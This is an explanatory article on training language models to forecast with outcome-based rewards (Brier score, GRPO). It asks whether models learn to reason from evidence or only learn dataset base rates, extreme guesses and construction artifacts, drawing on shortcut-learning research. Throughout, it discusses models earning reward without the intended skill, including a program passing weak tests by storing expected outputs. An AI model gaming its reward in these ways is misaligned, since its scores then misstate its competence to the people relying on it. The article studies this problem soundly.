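# Language models trained on outcomes: learning how questions usually resolve versus reasoning about the world

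## Forecasting questions, outcome rewards and base rates

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model using only feedback on how well its answers matched what later happened. Researchers use it to teach models to forecast. They give the model a question about a future event, and the model ends its answer with a probability. A formula then calculates the reward from only that probability and the eventual outcome, so the model's reasoning isn't graded.

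A forecasting question asks about a future event and has fixed rules for deciding the answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, dated 12 December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024? The answer, "Yes", became known on 14 March 2024. Settling a question in this way is called resolving it. Many forecasting questions come from Polymarket, where traders bet real money on the answers, or from Metaculus, a forecasting site that does not use real money. Software writes others from news articles.

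Training on outcomes is attractive because real events supply answers in bulk, with no human labelling. But a model can raise its score by learning that most of the questions it sees resolve "No", as well as by getting better at weighing evidence, and the two can look much the same from the outside.

### One question, from text to reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces everything its model received for one question, which is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The prediction date is 3 December 2025, and the model reads nothing published after it. The resolution criteria require a written agreement signed on behalf of both governments, so an informal understanding or a one-sided pause in the fighting does not count.

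Summaries of ten news articles from between 21 November and 2 December follow, and they give conflicting evidence. A US official tells CBS News that Ukraine has agreed to a peace deal with only minor details left to settle. Al Jazeera reports that Russia calls the talks serious but rules out major concessions. In a PBS report, Putin describes the American proposals as a possible basis for talks and demands that Ukrainian forces withdraw.

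In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability between 0 and 1. A separate process determines the outcome from later news without seeing the forecast. The training events are already over, so the researchers don't have to wait for outcomes, but they withhold the later news from the model. They also use only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends, so that the model can't have learned the outcomes from that text.

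Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The reward is then

reward = −(p − y)²

A model that gives a ceasefire a probability of 0.10 receives a reward of −0.01 if none occurs and −0.81 if one does. Apart from a fixed penalty when the answer contains no readable probability, the reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.10 based on a close reading of the Russian negotiating position therefore earns the same reward as one based on the observation that such events rarely happen by the deadline.

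In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 Polymarket questions, drew a random prediction date for each between its opening and its scheduled close, and supplied news headlines from before that date. They trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because after one pass it had in effect learned how later events turned out, and a second pass led to severe overfitting.

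More recent systems let the model collect its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, train a model to search a dated news archive and forecast each question on several dates before it resolves, so that one outcome can be used to score several forecasts made with different amounts of information. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which a model forecasts open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. The training update treats the model's search queries as its own actions and excludes the text that the search tool returns.

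### How GRPO turns scores into training

A reward of −0.01 may reflect a good forecast or just an easy question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of this work, addresses this by comparing the scores of a group of answers to the same question. Older methods train a critic, a second model that estimates what score to expect. GRPO instead uses the group's own scores as the baseline, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

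Suppose the model answers the ceasefire question four times and, because its sampling is random, gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

| Stated probability | Reward if "No" | Advantage if "No" | Reward if "Yes" | Advantage if "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.090 | −0.059 | −0.490 | +0.241 |
| 0.15 | −0.023 | +0.009 | −0.723 | +0.009 |
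| 0.10 | −0.010 | +0.021 | −0.810 | −0.079 |
| 0.05 | −0.003 | +0.029 | −0.903 | −0.171 |

The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, but several forecasting teams drop this step because it can distort the probabilities.) The adjustment covers every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so if no ceasefire comes, training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the 0.05, good or bad. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a single realized outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome.

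The table also shows that a "Yes" pushes the model towards high numbers much harder than a "No" pushes it towards low ones. Over many questions, these pushes cancel when the stated probability matches the share that resolve "Yes". Lee and colleagues make the related point that one outcome is a very noisy guide to an event's underlying probability, noisier than a market price, but that the average over many similar events can be a better guide than the price.

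GRPO works the same way whichever questions the model treats as similar, but what the model learns from the averaging depends on that grouping. It learns something about negotiations if it groups the ceasefire question with other stalled peace negotiations, but if it groups the question with everything else in the training set, it learns how often questions in that set resolve "Yes".

### The Brier score and the forecaster who never reads

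The reward above is the negative of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to give meteorologists an agreed scale for judging forecasts after half a century of controversy. For yes-or-no events, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

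Its appeal as a reward is that honesty pays. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast p does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so a forecast above or below q worsens the expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident errors far more heavily.

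The q in that formula depends on what the forecaster knows. Ye and colleagues make this precise by splitting a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the loss from not having found evidence that was available on the date. The reporting gap is the loss from stating something other than the best probability that the gathered evidence supports. A model that looked nothing up and stated the best probability the question alone supports would have no reporting gap, though it would be poorly informed.

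With unlimited training, a proper score would still favour using the evidence, since closing either gap improves the expected score. In practice training is limited, and the dispute is about where a model ends up after a few thousand questions and a few hundred updates.

Consider, then, a forecaster who reads nothing and gives every question the same probability: the dataset base rate b, the share of questions in the set that resolve "Yes". On those questions the score is (1 − b)², and on the rest it is b². The average is

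b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

Forecasting the base rate on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the questions resolve "Yes", 0.21 when 30% do and 0.16 when 20% do. A score of 0.18 is therefore respectable on a balanced set, but worse than always answering 20% on a set where 20% of questions resolve "Yes". For this reason, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing Brier scores across different base rates in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

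The usual remedy is the skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / b(1 − b)

A skill score of 0 means a model does no better than the constant forecast, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative score means it does worse than the constant. In the scoring-rule experiments that supplied the ceasefire question, 28.5% of the 965 test questions resolved "Yes", so the constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.204. Turtel and colleagues report a score of 0.1861 for the model before training and 0.1648 after training with the Brier reward. These correspond to skill scores of about 0.09 and 0.19, so the untrained model was only slightly better than the constant forecast, and training roughly doubled its advantage.

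Even the skill score can overstate a forecaster's skill if the benchmark is weak. Siegert notes in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that a constant average is often a poor benchmark, because a trend or simple persistence can give a better one with almost no effort. For news questions, an equivalent benchmark would be a rule such as "whatever holds today will still hold at the deadline".

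### Splitting the score into parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score breaks into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

"Resolution" is confusing here because Murphy's term has nothing to do with how a question is settled. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives "discrimination ability" as an alternative, and the shorter "discrimination" also avoids the confusion.

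Computing the terms starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and the share of it that resolved "Yes", weighted by group size. Despite the name, lower values are better. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's share of "Yes" and the overall share, b, weighted the same way, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score from always forecasting b. It measures how hard the set is, and Zhu and Ebert write in a note on weather verification that it has nothing to do with forecast quality.

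Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which resolve "Yes". The first gives every question a probability of 0.5, and the second gives every question 0.2. The third gives 0.5 to 20 of the questions, 10 of which resolve "Yes", and 0.125 to the other 80, 10 of which also resolve "Yes".

| Forecaster | Reliability | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
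|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| Always 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 on 20 questions, 0.125 on 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 | 0.14 |

If these were one model at successive stages of training, its Brier score would have fallen by 0.1125 in total. Four fifths of that drop, 0.09, would have come from moving its forecasts to 0.2, which doesn't require telling one question from another. Only the remaining 0.0225 would have required separating more likely events from less likely ones.

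The two improvements also differ in how useful they are to a user. Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction after the fact can always fix reliability but cannot improve discrimination. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could have used simple arithmetic to move the always-0.5 forecaster to 0.2.

Forecasts that vary between questions can still score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a case in which events have six equally common probabilities from 0.05 to 0.55, averaging 0.30. His forecaster states five of the six exactly right, but says 1 whenever the truth is 0.55. Discrimination improves the Brier score by about 0.029, but the reliability penalty from that one overconfident forecast is about 0.034. The resulting score is about 0.215, worse than the 0.21 for always saying 0.3.

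The opposite mistake is to look only at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which the reliability term measures. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than the forecast 10%, but has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

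Turtel and colleagues fit a related model that splits the improvement from training into bias (the average level of the probabilities), information (how far the forecasts track outcomes) and noise (random scatter). For the model trained on the Brier reward, they estimate gains of 5.75% of the starting score from bias, 3.70% from information and 0.44% from noise. With a logarithmic reward, the gain from information falls to 1.29%, although the overall Brier score is almost identical. These are estimates from a statistical model, not direct measurements, but in both cases more than half of the estimated gain came from correcting the average level, which doesn't require telling questions apart. Training also shifted many forecasts towards low probabilities, as one would expect when 27.0% of the training questions resolved "Yes".

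### Three things a model could learn without reading the news

The information share does not necessarily measure reasoning about evidence, because a forecaster can separate likely from unlikely events without reading any articles. Three kinds of regularity could help a model do this.

The dataset base rate of 27.0% in that training set depends on which questions its makers wrote and how they phrased them. If they had reversed every question, asking for instance whether March would arrive without a ceasefire, the same events would have produced a rate of 73.0%.

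A reference-class frequency is how often events of a given kind happen, regardless of which questions people ask about them. For example, one can look in the history of wars for how often two countries at war sign a formal ceasefire within three months of similar talks, without using a question set. A model that has learned many such frequencies will assign low probabilities to ceasefires and high probabilities to routine announcements, and its forecasts will show genuine discrimination as a result.

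A construction artifact is a regularity between question and answer that comes from how somebody wrote or selected the question. Paleka and colleagues found an example in a set of questions that software had generated from news stories. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened, so the odd detail suggests that the answer is "Yes". How questions are selected can also give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects resolved questions and includes one from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "No".

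These regularities transfer differently outside the training set. A reference-class frequency remains useful as long as the world stays roughly the same. A construction artifact is useless once someone else writes the questions, or once the questions are about outcomes nobody can look up yet. The dataset base rate can make forecasts worse under a prior shift, in which the share of "Yes" answers changes but the evidence for each answer stays the same. The forecaster who learned to say 0.2 gets a Brier score of 0.34 on a set with 50% "Yes" answers, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5.

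However, all three raise the score on test questions drawn in the same way as the training questions, and so does reading the evidence well. Changes in a model's behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web before it forecasts. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, while its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per answer. They take the fall as a sign that the model had learned discipline with evidence, which may well be right, but a model that relied more on learned frequencies would also search less.

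Researchers disagree about what a model learns when outcome rewards raise its scores. It may learn to reason from the evidence about each event, or to reproduce how questions like those it trained on usually resolve. One view is that outcome rewards teach shortcuts because, as Lee and colleagues argue, a model can earn reward without sound reasoning far more easily in forecasting than in mathematics or programming. Another is that they teach forecasting skill that transfers. Turtel and colleagues support this view with their *Future-as-Label* model's gains on Metaculus questions written by people outside the project. A third view is that learning base rates is part of forecasting well. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes prompts based on this premise, which tell a model to start from how often similar events occur and adjust from there.

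## The case that outcome rewards teach shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that scores well on questions like those in training but fails where the intended skill would succeed. Researchers who expect outcome rewards to teach shortcuts have two kinds of support. First, in many experiments in other parts of machine learning, models earned high scores without the skill the tests were meant to measure. Second, the Brier score rewards the best forecast available from whatever information a model uses.

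### Models that were right for the wrong reasons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures drawn in the same way could show which of these rules the network had learned.

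A classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize each hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. This is very close to forecasting, because the classifier had learned little about lungs and was in effect predicting each hospital's base rate.

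Language researchers ran into the same problem with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). To build a large dataset called SNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The workers did this in predictable ways. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote the false hypothesis that she was not taking money for them.

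In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On one test set from MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 53.9%, against 35.4%. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" were all associated with false hypotheses, "cat" probably because so many of the source photographs showed dogs.

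They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. On SNLI, the best of these correctly labeled 93.4% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% of those it had got wrong. The lower score is still more than twice what random guessing among three labels would give, so this model had learned some inference along with the giveaways.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their model, which saw the hypothesis without the premise, did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and matched it on the other four. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. The researchers note that such a model may be using knowledge about the world, which they are willing to count as part of understanding language, or statistical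 quirks of the dataset. This is the same distinction as between a reference-class frequency and a construction artifact, and a hypothesis-only score can't separate the two.

A model that reads its whole input can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were labelling a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This rule usually works, but it fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor. They built a test set, HANS, from thousands of such sentences. It covers this rule and two narrower versions: that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words (a subsequence), and that it implies any complete clause or phrase inside it (a constituent).

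BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI. It scored 95% to 99% on the HANS examples where the rule gives the right answer. Where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored 16% on word overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, while random guessing would score 50%.

Their explanation matters more for forecasting than the scores do. Other work had shown that BERT could handle grammar that depends on telling subjects from objects, so it was probably capable of getting these examples right. But MultiNLI's training set contained 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it, and some of those 261 had other superficial cues to the answer, so training rarely required BERT to use that ability. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the original training set, BERT got essentially everything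 in HANS right and its ordinary MultiNLI score rose slightly. But when they left out of the added examples any passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow, BERT got 0% on sentences of that kind, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from added examples in which no passive sentence's hypothesis followed.

### Answering questions about pictures without looking

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that answered "2" to most "how many" questions and "white" to most questions about colour. On a standard dataset, a model given only the question scored 43.0%, while a widely used model also given the photograph scored 52.0%.

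They then rearranged the same photographs and questions so that, for each type of question, the common answers in training differed from those in the test. In one version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The widely used model's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and that of the winner of a 2016 competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

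This is close to a prior shift applied separately to each type of question. Even a model that used the photograph properly would lose accuracy if it also took account of which answers were common, because the frequencies it had learned were now misleading. The drop shows that the models relied heavily on learned frequencies, but not that they ignored the pictures. The competition winner scored 36.3% on the rearranged data, far above the question-only model's 16.0%.

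### What later models changed

Larger models avoid some of these shortcuts but still use others. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes a test in which researchers trained models on both sentences, then tested them on the hypothesis alone. BERT and a successor, RoBERTa, fell to about 35% on MultiNLI, no better than always guessing the most common label, while one older type of network still reached 45%. BERT had therefore not come to depend on giveaway words in the hypothesis alone. Yet BERT failed HANS, so passing one shortcut test is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

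On HANS, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 98.5% on word overlap for DeBERTa-v3, a later model trained on MultiNLI. But word overlap turned out to be the easiest part to fix. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), GPT-4 did well on it but no better than chance on the two narrower rules. *UNMASK* (2026) tests BERT again with ordinary training and finds the same failure, which the best correction method in the table below only partly fixes.

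| Model | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training (McCoy and colleagues) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT, HANS-like examples added (McCoy and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT, ordinary training (*UNMASK*) | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| BERT, best correction method (*UNMASK*) | 55% | 19% | 35% |
| GPT-4 (*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*) | 92–94% | 46–48% | 35–49% |

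*Accuracy on HANS examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.*

Models that handle images show a similar pattern. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Lucky guesses explain some of that, since many such questions are multiple-choice, but they can't explain a second result. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray dataset with every image removed. On held-out questions it beat all the leading image-reading models, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones, so reading them would not have revealed that it had seen no images.

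The closest parallel to outcome training comes from Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They took a model that answers questions about videos and trained it on 10,000 questions from the same templates as a benchmark of spatial reasoning. Its score on the benchmark rose from 36.7 to 57.1, a gain of 20.4 points. When they tested it without the video, training had raised its score from 25.9 to 44.7, a gain of 18.8 points. The benefit of seeing the video had grown by just 1.6 points, so the higher benchmark score is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning. The questions were full of regularities. For example, more than half of the counting questions had the answer 2. Brown and colleagues found similar patterns in CV-Bench, another benchmark built from templates. When a question there asked which of two objects was nearer and one of them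 was books, the answer was the books in 60 cases out of 64.

Brown and colleagues also separated prior knowledge from quirks of the question set, which hypothesis-only tests could not do. They trained a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and measured how much its score changed on the rest. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on the spatial benchmark but lowered it by 0.7 points on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level knowledge, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Models could answer MMMU's questions without the images mostly because of prior knowledge, while their success on the spatial questions came mostly from patterns that training could teach.

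Good design can remove most of these opportunities for shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) presents 522 visual tasks, of which a model without the images passed only 4 on all three attempts. Forecasting questions can't be freed of them to the same extent, because their wording carries real information about how likely the event is. A formal ceasefire within three months, for example, looks unlikely before one reads any articles. In some question sets, the wording makes answers far easier to predict. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers exceed 80% accuracy on one set generated from news articles.

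### Why the simplest feature wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied why a model would use a shortcut when better information is available. They used artificial data in which they controlled how simple each clue was. A simple clue was a number that was positive for one category and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated them. For a complex clue, the categories alternated across five or seven bands of values, so separating them took several thresholds. Each clue alone was enough to give the right answer every time.

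The networks used only the simple clue. Scrambling all the complex clues left their predictions unchanged, while scrambling the simple one made them no better than guessing. This held even with 249 complex clues and one simple clue. Yet when the researchers removed the simple clue, networks trained on the same amount of data learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

A further experiment made the simple clue unreliable, so that using it alone gave at most 95% accuracy, while the complex clues still gave 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple clue and scored about 95%. This is the most worrying result for anyone who expects a good scoring rule to make a model follow the evidence, because the networks fell about five points short on the same distribution they had trained on, and a search over training settings didn't change that.

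The likely reason is that training improves a network in small steps, each of which changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error most at that moment. A single cut helps with almost every example from the first step, while one cut through a banded clue helps very little until the others are in place. By the time the simple rule is working, few errors remain to push the network towards anything else. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that the usual training objective encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Shah and colleagues measured which clues the networks ended up using, not the order in which they learned them, but they cite earlier experiments in which networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

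It is unclear how much of this applies to a large language model. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and their own rigorous results cover only very shallow networks. A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, and reading a news report may already be easy for it. But BERT also started with useful knowledge and didn't apply it. Even if reading news reports is easy for a language model, lowering all its probabilities by a similar amount must be among the smallest changes training can make, since it requires no new way of telling questions apart.

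### The best forecast from whatever the model uses

Simplicity bias is about how networks learn, but the other half of the case is about what they learn from, and it would hold even for a perfect learner.

Let I stand for the information that actually affects a model's forecast, which may be much less than what the model receives. Among all the questions that look the same to the model on that information, some share resolves "Yes". Call this share P(Yes | I). The model must give all of those questions the same forecast, r(I). Averaging over all questions, written E, its Brier score is

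E[(r(I) − y)²] = E[P(Yes | I) × (1 − P(Yes | I))] + E[(r(I) − P(Yes | I))²]

This applies the earlier single-event formula to each group of look-alike questions, and again only the second term depends on the forecast. The model's best forecast is therefore P(Yes | I) *for any I*. If the model uses only the question's wording, its best forecast is P(Yes | wording). If it uses no information, all questions look alike and its best forecast is the dataset base rate.

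Suppose 20% of the questions in a set resolve "Yes". From the wording alone, a model can sort them into two equal halves, one where 35% resolve "Yes" and one where 5% do. With news articles, it can split each half into two equal groups. The "Yes" rates are then 55% and 15% in the first half, and 9% and 1% in the second.

| Information the model uses | Best forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.160 |
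| Wording | 0.35 or 0.05 | 0.138 |
| Wording and articles | 0.55, 0.15, 0.09 or 0.01 | 0.117 |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so a check on calibration would find nothing wrong with the one who never reads.

The score does favour a forecaster who reads the articles. Adding information improves the best possible score by the average squared change it makes to the forecasts, which is 0.021 for the articles here. A defender of outcome rewards can fairly say that the incentive to read lasts as long as the articles are informative. But the reward depends only on how well the model separates the questions, not on how it does so. If some pattern of phrasing happened to divide the questions into the same four groups, a model that had learned the pattern would also score 0.117, and training would not favour a model that reads over it. The articles would then add nothing to the score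 of the model that had learned the pattern, so it would have no incentive to read them.

The BERT result fits this description. Word overlap gave the right answer on most of the training examples it applied to, so learning grammar could improve the score only on the few exceptions. Adding examples in which word overlap failed made grammar more useful for improving the score. For forecasting, the equivalent would be training questions whose wording suggests a different answer from the one the evidence supports. Whether a training set contains enough of these depends on who wrote the questions.

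### What a thousand outcomes can teach

A model with unlimited data could learn how often questions resolve yes, both overall and for each kind of question, and what every article means. It learns some of these much sooner than others when the number of outcomes is limited.

An estimated share has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of

√(b(1 − b) / n)

where b is the true share and n the number of outcomes. If 20% of questions resolve "Yes", 1,000 outcomes fix the overall rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose that those 1,000 questions fall into 50 narrow classes, such as ceasefires or product launches, with 20 questions each. For a single class the standard error is about 9 points. One would expect four "Yes" answers in a class of 20, but two or six would be nothing unusual, and a model going by its outcomes would conclude that the rate was 10%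 or 30%.

Learning from a class of only 20 outcomes can make forecasts worse. Using each class's own average adds about 0.16 / 20 = 0.008 to the Brier score, because the averages are unreliable. Using the overall rate for every class instead adds the average squared difference between the true class rates and the overall rate. The two increases are equal when class rates typically differ from the overall rate by about 9 points. If they differ by less, a model limited to these two options scores better by using the overall rate for every question. Estimating every class's rate to within 1.3 points would take 1,000 outcomes per class, or 50,000 questions in total, five times the 10,000 Polymarket questions described earlier.

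Learning how an article should change a forecast is harder than learning how a class of questions usually resolves. The effect of an article depends on who is speaking, what they have said before and how close the deadline is, and very few questions share all of that. By contrast, if a model's forecasts are too high or too low on average, the error shows up in the same direction in every batch of training questions.

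This arithmetic assumes that the model learns everything from outcomes. But a pretrained model has already learned that warring countries rarely sign ceasefires at short notice, so it doesn't need 20 examples of this. Some skills also apply across classes of question. Discounting officials' optimism, for example, could help with ceasefires, trade deals and construction projects, so the model could learn it from far more than 20 questions. It would take experiments to find out how much such general skills contribute. The arithmetic still shows that if a score improves quickly on a thousand questions, the first gains probably came from the overall level.

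### Reward without sound reasoning

Lee and colleagues describe another way outcome rewards can teach shortcuts, which they call the simple reward structure problem. A model can move its forecast towards 0% or 100% and earn a higher reward if the guess is right, whether or not its research supports that much confidence. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, they argue that it is nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound intermediate steps.

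Lee and colleagues worry about extreme forecasts, which are a different failure from forecasting the base rate. If a fair coin came up heads in training, a model that memorizes the outcome and forecasts 100% gets a perfect score on that question. But if the coin is flipped again, the same forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as forecasting 50%. A memorized answer in mathematics would still be correct the second time. They add that similar events are scarce in forecasting, which makes this kind of overfitting easier.

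A test on new questions reveals overconfidence, because overconfident forecasts score badly there. If the new questions come from the same source, however, the test doesn't reveal whether a model has learned the dataset's base rate or the question writers' habits. The base-rate shortcut is therefore harder to detect with such a test, and the argument about easy rewards applies to it at least as well as to extreme forecasts.

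Lee and colleagues assert the contrast with mathematics without testing it, and they state it too strongly. A wrong method can also give the right answer in mathematics. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gives the correct answer, 1/4. Joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Guessing that the number always doubles works for up to five points but fails at six, where the maximum is 31. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, and a program can pass a weak set of tests by storing the expected outputs.

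The remaining difference is one of degree, but it can be large. If the answers to a set of mathematics problems are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that always gives the same answer earns a reward once in a thousand problems. In the forecasting example above, a model can lower its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16 by moving every forecast from 0.5 to 0.2, without reading the questions or articles. That is about two thirds of the way to 0.117, the best possible score from the wording and articles.

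Forecasting also differs from mathematics in that sound reasoning can earn a lower reward than careless reasoning, a point Lee and colleagues touch on when they discuss noise. An event with a 20% chance will happen one time in five, and when it does, a careful forecaster who said 0.2 gets a reward of −0.64, while a reckless one who said 0.9 gets −0.01. A sound solution to a mathematics problem earns the full reward every time, provided that the answer key is correct. So a mathematics reward can credit bad reasoning but rarely penalizes good reasoning, whereas a forecasting reward regularly does both. Software that checks every step of a proof can keep bad reasoning from being rewarded in mathematics, but no comparable check exists for a forecast.

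Lee and colleagues propose rewarding more than the outcome. Another model could judge whether the reasoning is appropriate. Trainers could also ask related subquestions, such as whether a candidate will lead the October polls as well as whether she will win. The theory is that real understanding should produce coherent answers to both. Subquestions would reduce the reward for a lucky extreme guess. They would do less to stop a model from relying on base rates, since one that knows how often such questions resolve "Yes" can answer the subquestions the same way.

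## The case that outcome rewards teach forecasting skill

Researchers who train forecasting models accept that a single outcome can reward a lucky guess, but they argue that luck, unlike skill, cancels out over thousands of questions. As evidence, they point to trained models that score better than the original models on events that happened after those in the training data.

An earlier method used outcomes only to choose examples for a model to copy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) credit it to Halawi and colleagues, who in 2024 fine-tuned a model on reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the prediction market's. Beating the market on one question takes little skill. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, every forecast above 60% beats it. Lee and colleagues explain that Halawi's team therefore accepted only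 forecasts within 15 percentage points of the market price, here 60% to 75%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning drops the comparison with the market. It also keeps sampling new reasoning as the model changes, so the model learns from its current mistakes as well as its successes.

### Averaging out the luck

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, also uses noisy labels. After "The minister said on", each article gives one weekday, but a model trained on enough articles learns roughly how often each day follows. Resolved questions could teach probabilities in the same way. *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* argues that pretraining was general, whereas reinforcement learning on code and mathematics covers only short, self-contained tasks, and that forecasting could make training general again.

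Suppose that events of some kind have a 15% chance of happening, and that the model sometimes forecasts 0.10 and sometimes 0.30. The lower forecast gets 0.08 more reward when the event doesn't happen and 0.32 less when it does. Its average advantage is 0.02 per question, but the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.14 because of chance, so one question gives almost no evidence about which forecast is better. Over 200 questions, the average advantage is about twice its standard error.

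Lee and colleagues argue that, through the same averaging, outcomes can eventually be a better guide than market prices. If the market is consistently 5 percentage points off on a kind of event that happens 30% of the time, the average of the outcomes becomes more accurate than the price after about 84 questions. This works only if the market's errors are in the same direction. Averaging prices would cancel independent errors, and would do so faster, because prices vary less than outcomes. A model trained on outcomes could therefore surpass the market where the market has a persistent bias, while one trained only on prices would tend to copy the bias.

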